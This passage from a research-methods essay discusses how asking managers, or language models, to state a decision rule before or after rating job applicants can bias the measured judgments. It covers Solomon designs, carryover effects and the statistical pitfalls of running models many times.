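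Studies using Solomon's design have found, but not consistently, that asking questions before a treatment can change its apparent effect. In *Can Research Assessments Themselves Cause Bias in Behaviour Change Trials?*, McCambridge, Butor-Bhavsar and colleagues (2011) found only ten suitable studies of behaviour outside the laboratory. In one, some Norwegian students trained to teach their peers about sex and others did not, and some students in each group first completed an 80-item questionnaire. Six months later, among students who had already had sex before the study, 70% of the trained students and 51% of the untrained students who had completed the questionnaire had used a condom the last time they had sex. Among those who had not completed it, 43% of the trained students and 52% of the untrained students had done so.

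The training would have appeared to raise condom use by 19 percentage points if everyone had completed the questionnaire, as in an ordinary trial, and to lower it by 9 points if nobody had. However, the pattern was weaker and no longer significant after 12 months, and the groups seem to have lost students at different rates.

A study of cervical screening among Cherokee women found a difference in the opposite direction, though it could easily be due to chance. Health education raised attendance by 6 percentage points among women whom researchers had interviewed beforehand and by 13 among the others. McCambridge and colleagues conclude that there are too few good studies to say whether questions given before a trial generally bias its results. Those studies also measured behaviour weeks or months after the questions, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a manager states a rule and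 gives a rating five minutes later.

French and colleagues think Solomon's design is worth the extra resources only when there are several signs that measurement will seriously bias a trial. That is sensible when the first test's effect is just a source of bias. But a study of rule reports is meant to measure the effect of asking for a rule, so it needs groups that aren't asked.

The extra groups also create more chances of a false alarm. Sawilowsky (1996), in *Controlling Experiment-wise Type I Error of Meta-analysis in the Solomon Four-group Design*, simulated a popular procedure for analysing the four groups, in which researchers run one test after another until something is significant. When no effect existed, the procedure gave a significant result about 12–14% of the time, instead of the intended 5%. Comparing the judgment-only, filler and rule-first arms in all three possible pairs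 likewise gives a false alarm rate of about 12%. The simplest remedy is to name one main comparison before collecting any data, which should be R − F for the effect of stating a rule.

### Why alternating the order is not enough

Researchers often deal with order effects by counterbalancing, giving each order to half the participants. This keeps order from favouring one condition, but it doesn't remove reactivity. Suppose half the managers state a rule first and average 5.6, while the other half rate the applicant before an unexpected rule question and average 5.0. The overall average is 5.3, which is still 0.3 above the 5.0 that managers give when nobody has asked them for a rule.

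A study could also have every manager rate applicants both with and without stating a rule, which would require fewer managers. As Greenwald (1976) explains in *Within-Subjects Designs*, comparing people with themselves removes the differences between them. If a manager's ratings in the two conditions correlate at 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes about 1,060 managers in total, instead of about 7,000 in two separate groups.

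The saving is worthless if the rule stays in the manager's mind. Suppose her rating without a rule would normally be 5.0, but is 5.5 if she stated a rule for the previous applicant. The two orders then give

without a rule, then with one: 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6

with a rule, then without one: 5.6 − 5.5 = 0.1.

The average is 0.35, just over half the true effect. Only the ratings that managers give first are free of this carryover, and analyzing only those ratings is equivalent to using separate groups.

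Counterbalancing works when each condition affects the other equally. *The Problem of Carryover Effects* gives the example of reading a list of colour names and naming colours.

 

Practice or boredom may change whichever task comes second, but *The Problem of Carryover Effects* expects the change to be about the same in either order, so it cancels out. The effect of stating a rule doesn't cancel out this way, because it can carry over to a later rating made without a rule, while rating without a rule first may have little effect on a later rating made with one. McGraw Hill's *Research Methods in Psychology* calls this imbalance differential transfer. Athabasca University's *Advantages and Disadvantages of Within-Subjects Designs* makes the same point about deep breathing. People who have learned it may keep using it when told not to, so an experimenter can't return them to the control condition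 and needs separate groups.

Russo and colleagues tested each student under several reporting conditions, and tried to limit carryover by training everyone in all the methods in an earlier session. The training may have evened out the order effects, but it also meant that students in the silent condition had already practised reporting their thoughts. A study of rule reports should avoid such training, because people in the judgment-only arm would then have recently stated rules.

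A safer way to gain some of the same precision is to have every manager rate a few other applicants before the office assigns her to an arm. No manager has heard the rule question yet, so it can't affect these early ratings. The analysis can then adjust for how generous each manager is in general. If the early ratings correlate at 0.7 with the main rating, the number of managers needed falls by about half, from 3,500 per arm to 1,800.

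Greenwald points out that assigning people to separate groups also creates a context. A manager who rates only one applicant has nobody to compare him with, and may rate him differently from a manager who has already rated several. A study of ordinary hiring should therefore include a realistic number of files in every arm.

### When the judgment conforms to the report

Suppose the researcher scores each rule report by how well it predicts the same manager's ratings of a series of applicants. The average correlation is .70 in the rule-first arm and .50 in the judgment-first arm. The higher correlation may mean that managers describe their rules more accurately when asked before rating applicants, or that their ratings conformed to what they had just written.

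The study can address this by scoring each report against judgments made without any report. All the managers first rate one set of applicants without knowing they will be asked for a rule. The office then randomly assigns each manager to state a rule either before or after rating a second set, and scores every report against both sets of ratings. The results might look like this.

| | Match with the second set | Match with the first set, rated before any rule question |
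|---|---|---|
| Rule stated before the second set | .70 | .40 |
| Rule stated after the second set | .50 | .45 |

Rules stated beforehand now look slightly worse as descriptions of how managers normally decide. Most of their apparent advantage arose because the ratings had moved toward the rule. If these rules had also matched the first set of ratings at .70, while the other reports stayed at .45, the researcher could conclude that asking beforehand produces better descriptions.

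The same check helps with post-hoc explanations, because a rule that a manager invents to justify her last few ratings will probably fit those ratings better than earlier ones.

Some drop between the columns is normal, because people don't judge consistently. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of dilemmas, the same ratings given a week apart correlated at only .66. At that level of consistency, even a perfect description of a person's stable views could correlate with one set of ratings at no more than √.66, or about .81. The applicants in the two sets may also differ. Both groups face these problems, so the useful measure is the difference between the two groups' drops.

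A lower rating for the applicant with the gap from managers who wrote "reliability" than from those who wrote "initiative" wouldn't be enough to show that stating a rule changed their judgments. The two groups might have differed anyway, since sorting people by what they say can reveal preferences they already had, as Chen and Risen showed for choices.

French and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement for medical trials, in which only some participants answer questions about how a treatment might be working. Similarly, the office could ask a random subset of managers for their rules and collect only ratings from the rest. Because stating a rule can't have affected those other ratings, the office can use them to check whether the subset's rules fit how managers rate applicants on average. To check whether a particular manager has described her own rule correctly, though, the office needs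 ratings she made before being asked for it.

### What differs with a language model

Unlike a person, a model can start from the same text in every arm of the study. The researcher can therefore compare its judgments case by case and score its reports against judgments it makes in fresh contexts, where nobody has asked for a rule.

Software often processes several prompts together to save time, which can cause errors even when each prompt has its own context. Kang found that this batching distorted some of the model's replies on a later version of the software, and repeated the affected checks one prompt at a time. Reblitz-Richardson found an error in how the program handled prompts of different lengths in the same batch. Neither problem changed the main results, but rerunning a sample of the prompts one at a time is an easy precaution.

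The researcher can also change the rule and leave everything else alone. Suppose a model writes a rule about reliability 70% of the time and then gives an average rating of 5, and writes one about initiative 30% of the time and then gives a 7. Its rule-first average is

0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 7 = 5.6.

Inserting each rule in turn, as Kang did with yes-or-no answers, would show whether the rule's wording accounts for the two-point difference. Comparing averages would miss this effect if the model's judgment-only average were also 5.6.

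Running a model thousands of times makes a study look larger than it is. Suppose a researcher gives a model 40 scenarios, 50 times each in the rule-first and filler arms. Ratings vary between runs of the same scenario with a standard deviation of 1.0, and the effect of stating a rule varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average effect is

√(0.6²/40 + 2 × 1.0²/2,000) = 0.10.

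Treating the 2,000 ratings per arm as independent would leave out the first term, the variation between scenarios, and give a standard error of 0.03. An average effect of 0.15 would then appear to be almost five standard errors from zero instead of one and a half. More runs per scenario would barely help, because even an unlimited number would leave a standard error of 0.095. Using 80 scenarios with 25 runs each keeps the total at 2,000 ratings per arm and lowers the standard error to 0.074.

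The same mistake occurs in research on people. McCambridge and colleagues describe a study of 5,680 schoolchildren in which alcohol lessons seemed to affect how often the children drank, but only when the analysis ignored how they were grouped.

Runs can also be linked in ways that are easy to miss. Reblitz-Richardson started the random-number generator from the same point for every scenario, so the tenth run of one scenario used the same random numbers as the tenth run of another. Allowing for this widened the affected intervals by 10–48%. One interval that had excluded zero, running from 0.02 to 0.18, now ran from 0.00 to 0.19. The results also describe only the model tested, however many scenarios the researcher uses.

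If the model answers with labels such as A and B, the researcher should swap what they stand for in half the runs of every arm, then translate the answers back before averaging. The results for each version are worth reporting separately, because the average can hide large differences between them, as it did in Kang's pilot. The researcher should also use the model's usual chat format throughout. When Reblitz-Richardson gave OLMo-3 pressure-free scenarios in plain text, it seemed more cautious when acting than when judging, but the difference reversed in its own chat format.

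Cases on which the model is nearly certain can hide an effect, so researchers should screen them out or measure log-odds. They should use separate runs for screening and for estimating the effect, and include the same cases in every arm.

Selecting cases by the same answers used to estimate an effect can make an effect appear where there is none. On scenarios that Reblitz-Richardson selected using Tulu 3's choices, pressure seemed to widen the gap between acting and judging by 0.051. But making the same selection from the versions without pressure produced an equally large difference, so the selection alone could explain the result. Across all 586 scenarios, the estimate was 0.001.

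Researchers should also keep track of hidden reasoning. If they can turn it off, they should either do so in every arm or compare the arms with it on and off. If they can't, they should record its length and, where possible, check it for rules in the judgment-only arm. But forcing an immediate answer can change what the study measures. When Reblitz-Richardson made GPT-OSS-20B answer with a single letter and no reasoning, the letter matched the model's freely generated answer only 69% of the time.

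A finding of no effect is more convincing if the study includes a condition that should produce one. For example, the researcher could insert a rule that any applicant with a gap must get a low rating. If that rule doesn't lower the ratings, the researcher can't conclude much about the model's own rules. If it does, the study can detect a large effect but may still be too small to detect a subtle one.

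### Matching the design to the question

| Research question | Order to use | Control needed | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does stating a rule change the judgment? | Rule-first | Filler arm, plus a judgment-only arm | Stating a rule changes the average judgment by R − F |
| Does stating a rule change how much one feature counts? | Rule-first, with the feature varied at random | Filler arm with the same variation | Stating a rule changes the effect of that feature |
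| Does expecting to explain change the judgment? | Judgment-first, with the rule question announced | Judgment-only arm | Expecting to explain changes the judgment |
| How well can people describe their usual decisions? | Judgment-first, with an unexpected rule question | Other judgments by the same people without a report, and observers who see their choices | Reports match usual decisions to the degree measured, and better than outsiders can if they beat the observers |
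| Does giving a judgment change the report? | Both orders, after everyone has read the case | Reports written before the judgment | Giving the judgment changes the report, although people may have decided earlier |
| Does fixing criteria early reduce bias? | Rule before the case | Rule after the case but before the judgment, plus a judgment-only arm | Early criteria reduce the influence of the unwanted feature, but may not make judgments more accurate |
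| Does the content of a model's rule change its answer? | Rule-first, with the rule inserted | The same case with a different rule of the same length | The content of the rule changes the answer to that case |
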